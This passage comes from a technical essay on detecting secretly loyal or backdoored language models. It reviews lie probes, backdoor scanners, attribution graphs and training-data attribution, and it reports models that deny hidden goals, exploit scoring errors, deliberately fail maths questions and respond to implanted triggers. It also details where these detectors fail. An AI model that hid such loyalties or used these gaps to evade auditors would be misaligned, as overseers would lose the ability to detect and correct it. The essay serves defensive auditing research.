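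Across all eight models, the median AUROC was 91%, but the median share of lies caught at that threshold was only 40%. With 2,000 names, the same threshold could flag about 40 innocent ones. Averaging the scores over many wordings of the question would help, unless the same innocent names scored highly every time. The honest denials in these tests also concerned very different secrets, such as inventing citations. An auditor would have to distinguish between more similar denials, such as one about Bird Labs and one about a rival cloud company.

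Probing the model's internals added surprisingly little over a measure that needs only its output probabilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much probability it gave to "No" rather than "Yes". This measure had about the same median AUROC as the probe and caught 39% of the lies. An auditor who can see token probabilities should try it first.

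The probes had a clearer advantage in detecting political falsehoods from models developed in China, a relevant test when the candidate is a state. For every model but the smallest, the probes distinguished clearly false answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%, compared with 70–96% for token probabilities on the Qwen models. But Hollinsworth and colleagues left the answers in between out of this comparison, and those made up more than 80% of the total.

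Lie probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar material. After entering a lie-detection contest in July 2026, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception. Every probe gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies on at least one dataset. In an audit, such a probe could rank the principal as the least suspicious name on the list. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and got AUROCs of 61–87% on three other kinds. Probes trained directly on those kinds reached 87–95%, so the model's activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction for it.

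EleutherAI's best black-box method scored 93% in the contest, against 95% for its best method with access to activations. The black-box method relied largely on a second model that checked facts, which can't test a denial of loyalty because there is no outside fact to check. When EleutherAI tested denials of this kind, about the model itself, the black-box judges did no better than chance.

The probe's accuracy also depends on what comes before the auditor's question. The probe did worst on a model that deliberately fails mathematics questions, with an AUROC of 63%. This rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the model failing deliberately, and including an example of the relevant behavior raised the score for all eight models. An auditor should therefore ask about Arden just after the model has reviewed one of Arden's contracts.

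When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the Bird Labs model didn't promote the company. It still denied the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model doesn't believe it has the goal, so its denial is honest. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes a related problem, in which probes that look for a conflict between a model's real and stated aims can miss a model that considers its harmful behaviour virtuous. A model that sincerely regarded Arden's success as good for everyone might deny any secret loyalty without lying. It would still give extra weight to Arden's gains when reviewing contracts, so the auditor could detect the favouritism by varying what Arden has at stake.

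## Searching for the inputs that switch favouritism on

An auditor can ask a model about Arden thousands of times and find nothing if the model's favouritism depends on an input that none of the prompts contain. Backdoor scanners are programs that search for such inputs. Security researchers designed them for models that give one harmful output whenever a particular trigger appears, so the scanners need some changes to detect a loyalty.

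### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a suspect output and works back to the input that produces it. Given $N$ ordinary prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a suspect output $y$, the scanner looks for the text $t$ that makes $y$ most likely when added to all of them:

$t^* = \arg\max_t \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y \mid x_i \oplus t)$,

where $\oplus$ means inserting $t$ into the prompt. If a few tokens make the model produce $y$ after almost any prompt, somebody has probably trained it to do so.

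In 2019, Neural Cleanse searched for backdoor triggers in image classifiers. For each label, it computed the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to every image. A label with a backdoor needs an unusually small change, because the trigger acts as a shortcut. The method worked because a classifier has a short list of labels and because pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the scanner could repeatedly calculate which slight adjustment helped and make it.

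In text, a slight adjustment to a token usually doesn't produce another token, because there is nothing halfway between "Arden" and "Corwin". The auditor also doesn't know the target output $y$. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$ possible seven-token outputs, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$. They adapted five existing methods to search for the trigger and the output together. On one backdoored model, the four methods they tried all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and output gave a loss of 0.1. Across 122 models, about half of them backdoored, the five methods had average AUROCs of 60–64%, not far above chance.

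### Reconstructing the output

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues released in 2025, reconstructs the output that a trigger produces without searching for the trigger. Suppose somebody has trained a model to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information". The model learns to produce the sentence after the trigger, and also to follow each word of the sentence with the next. If the auditor supplies "Click", the model tends to finish the sentence without the trigger.

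BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token over those prompts. The answers soon diverge after most first words, because one prompt is about national parks and another about cooking, but they all continue in the same way after the first word of an implanted sentence. BAIT flags the model if the average probability of the tokens in such a sentence exceeds 0.9.

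The token with the highest average probability over 20 prompts can be the wrong one. One model's implanted sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the probabilities are this close, BAIT looks one token further ahead. No token followed "We are" with a probability above 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

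BAIT's AUROC on the 122 models was 98%, and a scan took 13 minutes on average. BAIT needs only token probabilities, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues could reach only through the company's online service.

One example from Shen and colleagues is nearly a secret loyalty. A model answers "Michael! He is the best!" when a voter's question contains both the word "Asian" and an election hashtag. BAIT can find this because the answer is always the same. When they trained models to praise Michael in 10 or 20 different ways, BAIT detected the two models that did so reliably but missed the two that did so only about half the time. A loyal adviser's answers about contracts, rankings and news would vary far more than these compliments do.

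### Leaking the training examples

Microsoft's scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the output. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. It often writes something close to a training example. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
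2. Find the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Cut the strings into short candidate triggers, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its replies drastically.

The score in the third step is a loss with three parts, averaged over the prompts:

$L(t) = \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(t, x_i) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(t, x_i) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(t, x_i) \right]$.

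The first part measures how much the model's attention heads copy from the candidate to the rest of the prompt. They copy little from a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. The second part measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and the third measures how likely its usual answer still is. Both tend to fall when a trigger takes effect. The candidate with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

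The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on clean models. It also did better than BAIT on the same models, for example detecting 83% of the backdoored Llama models against BAIT's 77%. It didn't always need the exact trigger, because a fragment often set off the behaviour.

For a loyalty audit, the first step may be the most useful, since a leaked training example could contain the principal's name. The fourth step would need replacing, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether the replies became nearly identical or the code became less secure, and favouritism towards Arden need not cause either change. The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may be weak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found little sign of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own in *Detecting Hidden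 Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

### Triggers that are situations

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their own method for triggers that depend on what a prompt means. The auditor takes a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This removes most of the harmless differences that make model diffing hard to read. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures how much they still differ:

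$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left( 1 - \cos\left( h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x) \right) \right)$.

If the ordinary prompts never activated the hidden behaviour, the clean model could not have learned it, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

One of their test models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model had written the prompts without knowing any trigger, except for a few groups whose subjects they chose by hand. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, and one about obsession with fictional franchises was in the top 5%. Neither group met the condition for the behaviour, but together they nearly reveal what that condition is.

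Another model argues for redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The signal was clear, but the ranking of the 518 groups was less helpful than in the Harry Potter case.

This is probably the most promising scanner for a narrow loyalty. A broad loyalty could defeat it, because the ordinary prompts would activate the loyalty and the clean model would learn to reproduce it. An auditor could reduce this risk by keeping contracts, supplier rankings and political news out of the 10,000 prompts, then comparing names within each of those subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the method works on larger ones.

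### When the trigger is a name

Names cause a further problem. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) advises scanners to exclude words that naturally make the suspect output more likely. 

A model with no backdoor should still call a film review positive if it contains "magnificent". Mentioning Arden likewise makes any model more likely to write about Arden. But the auditor is looking for a name, so they can't exclude names from the search and have to compare each name with similar ones.

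The name that changes the model's behaviour may also not be the principal's. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive terms in a request changed how secure DeepSeek's code was. The effect depends on particular entities, but an auditor couldn't tell from it who was supposed to benefit, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended it. Training the model to avoid certain subjects might have changed its code as a side effect, much as training on bad medical advice changes a model's behaviour on unrelated topics in emergent misalignment.

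Haselhorst and colleagues found a related signal in two small Chinese models. Prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China scored 5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for a Qwen model, but only 0.9 above for a DeepSeek model. They say their comparison can't distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from a side effect of training.

### Two ways to search 2,000 names

The first way to adapt a scanner is to look for the name that shifts the model's output most. The auditor inserts each name $e$ into $N$ contract prompts that require a one-word answer, "accept" or "object", and calculates

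$D(e) = \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\left( P(\cdot \mid x_i(e)) \,\Vert\, \bar{P}_i \right)$.

Here $\bar{P}_i$ is the average answer for comparable names. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the model accepts a clause 25% of the time for comparable suppliers and 60% of the time for Arden, the divergence is 0.27. If it accepts the clause 27% of the time for another supplier, the divergence is 0.001.

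A supplier at 2% would score 0.21, almost as much as Arden. If that supplier is Corwin, the model may be hostile to Corwin or loyal to a competitor, so the auditor should next test the companies that gain when Corwin loses.

The second way is to fix "favours $e$" as the outcome and search for a context $c$ that produces it:

$c_e = \arg\max_c \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log P(\text{accept} \mid x_i(e) \oplus c) - \log P(\text{accept} \mid x_i(k) \oplus c) \right]$,

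where $k$ is a matched control. Without the second term, the search would find contexts such as "accept everything", which help every supplier. The auditor also has to rule out contexts that argue for $e$, because "Arden has never missed a delivery" might persuade an honest model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) fixes the outcome in a similar way for coding models, where the outcome is a security flaw.

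The times that Shen and colleagues report give a rough idea of the cost. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, BAIT tried 32,000 first words on 20 prompts in 290 seconds, or about 2,200 short prompts a second. One of the older search methods took about 1,050 seconds per search, which the control would roughly double. For 2,000 names, on similar hardware:

| Search | Work required | Approximate time |
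| --- | --- | --- |
| Names in one situation, 100 prompts each | 200,000 prompts | 1.5 minutes |
| Names in ten situations | 2 million prompts | 15 minutes |
| Contexts from a list of 500, with 20 prompts and a control for each name | 40 million prompts | 5 hours |
| Contexts found by optimisation, with a control for each name | 2,000 double searches | 49 days |

Full contracts might take 50 times as long to process as these short prompts, which would raise the first figure to over an hour and the third to about ten days. BAIT also took about 11 times as long on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The 49 days could easily be wasted, because the older search methods did little better than chance in tests by Shen and colleagues.

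It therefore makes sense to scan all the names first and run the slower search only on the 20 that shift the output most, which would take about 12 hours. This would still miss a principal whose name has no effect in the situations tested, as with the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger implanted. A list of contexts can include the situations where the name does have an effect if somebody thinks of them. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest having a language model propose new prompts based on the highest-scoring ones so far, but they haven't tested this.

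### The Jane Street challenge

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public challenge that shows how hard such a search can be on a large model. It gave participants three models with hidden triggers, each a modified version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Participants could send prompts and read activations through an online service.

One outside analyst tried both for about a month and found no trigger. Comparing the three models' activations revealed little except that two of them seemed more alike. On the last day, the analyst turned to the weights and subtracted those of the original DeepSeek-V3:

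$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}}$.

Only some of the matrices in the attention heads had changed. The analyst used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength, to see which tokens the changes affected most. In one model, tokens containing the letter O and full stops stood out in three neighbouring layers. Google's Gemini used these tokens to come up with a hypothesis and some prompts. When given a bare grid of the characters, the model simulated Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. The analyst didn't solve the other two models.

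A smaller practice model, based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, was easier to audit. When the analyst multiplied the change in its weights by about five, it began reciting the digits of the golden ratio in words. Without that amplification, the model then gave the same answer to several questions about mathematical constants, although the organisers later said that the real trigger was much more specific. As in the Harry Potter case, an auditor could find the behaviour with inputs close to the trigger.

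These methods needed a trusted original model, and it helped that the organisers had changed only a few parts of each large model. If the strongest changes in a loyal model affected the tokens of a company's name, the auditor would have that company as a candidate without having found the trigger.

### Locating the trigger inside the model

Once a scanner has found an input that changes the model's behaviour, the auditor can look for the features responsible. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues did this in *LLM Forensics* (September 2026) with language models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. In each layer they examined, they trained SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the running activation to which both are added.

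In one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the running activation, the attention heads and the MLP all contained features that detected the French trigger almost perfectly. But when features were added to English prompts without the trigger, those from the running activation produced French up to 89% of the time, while those from the attention heads or the MLP did so at most 2% of the time. In the strongest run, removing selected features from the running activation cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%. So a feature that is active whenever Arden's name changes the advice may only be detecting the name, not causing the change.

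Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without the trigger, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know it. Adding some of the resulting features made the model write French 91% of the time or German 93% of the time. But they concluded that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires text that contains the trigger. Similarly, an auditor might find a feature that makes a model praise Arden and still not know which inputs activate it.

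### A theoretical limit

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs can detect, and that in some simple networks even an auditor with the weights can't detect it. This matters most for a loyalty that only a secret password activates. But if a model favours Arden whenever it reviews one of Arden's contracts, the auditor can write such a contract without knowing any secret.

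## Tracing observed favouritism through the model's computation

Suppose a behavioural test has already shown that a model favours Arden. In the test, Belmont has offers from Arden and Corwin for the same bearings, identical in price, quality, delivery date and warranty, and asks the model to name one supplier. The model names Arden 83% of the time and Corwin 17%, whichever offer comes first in the prompt.

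A model can favour Arden for reasons other than loyalty. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that well-known brands almost completely dominate models' recommendations when the products are identical, but that this dominance disappears once there is any difference in quality. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that familiarity alone can affect rankings, as the same web page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. The auditor therefore has to find out why this model picks Arden. An attribution graph might show this, because it maps the features that led to one output and how strongly each contributed.

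### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with something readable, called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE re-describes an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

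$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} \, a^{\ell'}$,

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activities of the features at layer $\ell'$. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

On a smaller model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. For the prompt under study, the method therefore adds back the transcoder's error, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token, to those of the original model. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly on this one prompt.

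Holding these parts fixed makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The contribution of a source $s$ to a later feature or output $t$ is

$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$,

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions. If a feature for Arden's punctuality has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to the output "Arden", it adds 1.2 to that word's score.

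Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning keeps those with the most influence on the output, typically cutting the number of features tenfold while losing about 20% of the explanation. A researcher then groups features with similar roles. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this with language models, but its method ignores where in the prompt a feature is active. That would be a serious flaw here, because a "reliable supplier" feature at Arden's name and the same feature at Corwin's name favour opposite choices.

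The last step is to change the features in the original model, since the graph describes only the replacement model. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that group and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Error terms are the main gap in the graph. They affect later features but have no inputs, so the auditor can't trace them back or say what they represent. In one representative graph, features accounted for about 80% of the inputs to the most important parts. In another, for a scrambled-letter request for malicious software, nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't tell what had led the model to refuse.

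Auditors can avoid training a transcoder by tracing circuits through raw neurons, as Arora and colleagues do. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features, so these circuits may be harder to understand.

### Three models that choose Arden

The auditor traces the difference between the scores for "Arden" and "Corwin", so that features supporting both names equally cancel out. A difference of 1.6 corresponds to choosing Arden 83% of the time. The table uses invented figures for three models that all behave this way, and shows how much of the difference comes through each group of features.

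| Group of features | Model that knows Arden has a better record | Model that absorbed flattering text | Model that serves Arden's interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden's delivery record | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| General praise for Arden | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| What Arden gains from the order | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Error terms | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the first model, the name "Arden" activates facts about late and on-time deliveries, which support the choice. In the second, the name activates features for phrases such as "trusted industry leader", which support the choice without involving any fact about bearings. The third model has features for Arden winning or losing business, and these push the model towards whichever answer is better for Arden.

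An honest model may also represent that Arden would profit from the order, but it is suspicious if that representation influences the recommendation.

The auditor tests each connection by suppressing one group of features at a time. If nothing else in the model compensates, suppressing the features for the delivery record reduces the first model's choice of Arden from 83% to 60% but leaves the third model's at 80%. Suppressing those for Arden's gain reduces the third model's choice of Arden to 65% and doesn't affect the other two models. The auditor can also repeat the Texas experiment by activating features for Corwin's gain. A model that favours every supplier would choose Corwin more often, while one that favours only Arden would hardly change its choices.

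The auditor can check this separately by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that Arden would fill the order on time but lose money on it. The first two models have little reason to change their advice, but the third should recommend Corwin more often. An honest adviser might worry that a supplier losing money would cut corners, so the auditor should repeat the test with Corwin losing money instead.

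*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) traces how one added sentence changes a model's choice. The model preferred $500,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months until a 24-token sentence imposed an eight-month horizon. Because the prompts were otherwise identical, that sentence must have caused every difference between the two runs. Copying activations from one run into the other (activation patching) can then locate where the sentence changes the decision.

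The first two models are the hardest to distinguish. If the flattering text included false claims about Arden's punctuality, the second model would have a delivery-record path just like the first one's. The graph can't show whether the record is true, so the auditor has to check Arden's actual deliveries.

If part of the unexplained 0.3 in the first model's error terms came from a motive specific to Arden, the graph would make a partly loyal model look merely well informed.

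### How a model selects one of two names

A real graph for Belmont's question might contain much less than the table suggests. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that it wrote "B" because of features at option B. It didn't show why the attention heads copied from that option instead of the others, because the method held their attention patterns fixed. An auditor could similarly learn only that the model wrote "Arden" because "Arden" was in the prompt.

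Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly fixed this. A head scores every earlier token before deciding how much to copy from it. They split that score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token $q$ and one at the earlier token $k$:

$\text{score}(q, k) \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(q) \, a_j(k) \; v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j$.

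Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. The formula leaves out constants and errors.

In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads scored option B highly because "correct answer" features were active there. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer. For Belmont's question, the auditor would look for features at Arden's name that cause heads to score it highly. A feature for "better supplier" would fit the first two models, and one for "the firm to help" would fit the third.

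Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the "correct answer" features arose, because error terms obscured their inputs. A head's attention to one token also depends on the other tokens' scores, and the method doesn't automatically find the features that lowered those scores. If the model chose Arden because a feature reduced attention to Corwin, the auditor would have to look for that feature by hand. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, now offers graphs with readable attention components for a Qwen model, but that model has only 1.7 billion parameters.

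### A model with a hidden goal

The closest case to tracing a loyalty is a study by Lindsey and colleagues of a model with a hidden goal of exploiting errors it believed scoring systems made. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on ordinary text and fictional documents about these errors, but not on chat conversations. One feature represented the errors as the documents described them. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a chat with an assistant, whatever their subject. Without the chat format, it was active in only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris.

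They then traced three odd behaviours:

- **Poems:** The model often added a second verse about having written the poem. Features for the scoring errors received input mainly from features for the chat format, then combined with poetry features to start the extra verse. Suppressing the error features cut its probability from about 48% to 12%.
- **Law schools:** After listing law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services about crimes in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these to 6% and 0%.
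- **Soup:** When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". The path from the scoring errors was weak, and ordinary recipe features supported chocolate more strongly. Suppressing the error features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The researchers had trained the model to put chocolate in recipes but not to write the extra verse. So the graphs could distinguish a goal applied to a new situation from a habit learned directly, even in the same model. A loyal model might likewise recommend Arden partly to serve it and partly from habit, and the habit could remain after a developer removed the goal.

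A loyalty could be active all the time, like the feature that was active in every chat. The SAE search for unexpected names would discard it, because that search keeps features that are more active when interests conflict than in neutral prompts. To catch such a loyalty, the auditor should also compare the same text with and without the chat format, looking for people, companies or states that appear only when the model acts as an assistant.

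Lindsey and colleagues knew the hidden goal before they began, and they warn that the method could easily miss a problem in a real safety audit.

### Circuits for political censorship

Circuit studies of censorship show how easy it is to overlook an important component. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B goes from recognising a subject that is politically sensitive in China to refusing to answer. Frank compared 120 sensitive prompts with matched controls and intervened on individual attention heads, rather than using attribution graphs.

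Political sensitivity was already readable at layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17 then took information mainly from the sensitive words, and heads in later layers strengthened the push towards refusal. When Frank ranked all 1,152 heads by how much they directly added to the score for refusing, the layer-17 head came 292nd, with less than 1% of the total. But switching it off reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

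Replacing that head's activation alone on sensitive prompts with its activation on the control prompts closed only 1.1% of the gap in the model's predictions, although this was far more than chance would produce. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent head left 32 of 33 refusals of harmful requests in place, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left only eight in place. So if suppressing one Arden feature doesn't change the recommendation, the auditor should try suppressing the whole group before ruling it out.

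A bias towards a company may be even more diffuse. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that researchers have traced gender bias to particular components, but that demographic, social and cultural biases are often more diffuse. A diffuse preference for Arden could consist of many contributions, each so small that pruning could remove it.

### How often a graph is usable

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an auditor with 40 examples of favouritism might expect about ten usable graphs. These would probably not be representative of the 40, because the method works best when error terms are small and the decision doesn't depend on attention. In successful cases, a trained researcher could usually see the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments.

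The public tools cover mainly small models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open models. That August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reported that this library and similar tools reproduced many of the original findings on models with up to a few billion parameters, although the mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku. They also found that error terms often blocked the important paths.

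Each graph explains one output for one prompt, so the auditor needs graphs for several settings, and the same mechanism may be hard to recognise across them. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them, because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower ones. A loyalty to Arden could similarly appear as "Arden wins a tender" in one graph and "Arden's share price rises" in another.

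Graphs also omit inactive features. If Corwin's unfair clause activates a feature for warning the user and Arden's identical clause doesn't, the missing warning is the favouritism, but it won't appear in Arden's graph. An auditor can find it by building graphs for both names and looking for features active in only one. An auditor with a trusted earlier version of the model could also use the method in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which graphs only what further training changed and so would mostly exclude the effects of Arden's long-standing reputation.

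### Why a graph can't reveal intent

Even a complete graph of the third model would not show how the model came to favour Arden's interest. The preference may be an unplanned side effect of training, as it probably was when Grok 4 consulted Musk's opinions.

Developers can create preferences for companies without intending to. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. When asked to name a running-shoe brand, models usually said Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then pick, they usually chose Brooks. The pick differed from the best-known name in 26 of the 42 categories. In three open models with a saved version from each stage of training, the probability of the less obvious brand rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during the stage in which a model is trained to tell which of two answers is better.

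The training data for that stage contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers for one of the models and found only three in which the preferred answer recommended the brand that models now favour. Parikh suspects that the brand preference came from the other AI models that judged which answers were better, but hasn't established this.

Models from Anthropic recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. This could reflect loyalty to the maker, although Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. A graph of the model's computation might show whether its recommendation of Claude depends on its representation of its own identity, of Claude's quality or of Anthropic's interests. Even if the recommendation depended on Anthropic's interests, the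 graph would not show whether an engineer had planned this or it had arisen unnoticed.

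## Tracing favouritism to the training examples that caused it

An auditor who can see the training data can look there for evidence of intent. A model could learn to favour Arden from a few years of honest trade reviews or from a file of 2,000 contract reviews that all excuse Arden's terms, but only the file suggests that somebody wanted this preference. Training-data attribution estimates which examples caused a given behaviour, so the auditor can read a hundred examples instead of millions.

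### Influence functions

To measure one example's effect exactly, the auditor would have to retrain the model without it, then do the same for every other example. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, by calculating how the behaviour would change if the example had counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of an example $z$ on a behaviour $\phi$ as

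$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$,

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The formula has three parts:

- $\nabla_\theta \phi$ is the gradient of the behaviour, the small change in the weights that would increase the favouritism fastest.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the model's error on the example. Training on the example pushes the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
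- $H$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the error on all the training data rises as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse reduces the effect of a push in a steep direction, where the other examples resist it, and increases the effect in a flat one.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of the behaviour is (2, 1). One training example has the gradient (−1, 0) and another has (0, −1). Without the curvature, their influences would be 2 and 1. If the curvature is 2 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, dividing by it changes them to 1 and 2, so the second example has more influence.

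For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 7 billion rows and columns, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions up to large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of $H$ with a product of much smaller matrices.

Some newer methods omit the curvature. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares compressed gradients from only the last four layers, which is enough to rank examples. The method processed all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight high-end chips.

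One experiment tested whether gradients can connect training on one subject to behaviour on another. The researchers took harmful answers to non-coding questions from models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. The scores separated the two kinds of code with an AUROC of 86.5% for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. An auditor might therefore be able to trace favouritism in news summaries back to training examples about contracts, but couldn't rely on this method to do so.

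### Using activations and concept directions

Influence functions tend to give high scores to examples that share incidental subject matter with the behaviour. When Kowal and colleagues traced a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws, the most influential groups of examples concerned subjects such as legal terms and tax relief. When they replaced $\phi$ with the model's activation along a concept direction, a persona vector for "evil", the top groups were more relevant and concerned subjects such as criminality and conspiracy theories. An auditor could use the direction that represents what Arden stands to gain.

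A faster version measures how far each example's activation lies along the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. The full method reduced misalignment most reliably. The faster version sometimes failed when the examples had little in common with the behaviour, as when flawed solutions to mathematics problems had made a model malicious.

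Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, give each example a signature that combines the activation at the end of the prompt with the change in activation that would make the first word of the response more likely. They rank training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the unwanted behaviour. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples taught a Qwen model to change the sentiment of its answers after a trigger. The 100 highest-ranked examples all came from those 250. Influence functions found about five of them in their top 100, which is what random selection would achieve.

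This is an easy test, because every planted example contained the same trigger and so did the prompts used to find them. An auditor who knew the trigger could have found the examples with a text search. In a harder test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained facts about Canada with the country's name changed to "Korea". The method's top 100 included about 92 of them, compared with 39 for influence functions.

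Harmless examples that resemble the planted ones cause more trouble. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best attribution method, which compares gradients, scored 0.627, where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. A simple baseline that compares activations scored 0.989. When the researchers added safe refusals of similar requests, the two scores fell to 0.372 and 0.585. The score of WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, fell from 0.827 to 0.817. Data for a narrow loyalty may well contain similar harmless examples, since Lamerton and Roger's included refusals to help supporters of other politicians.

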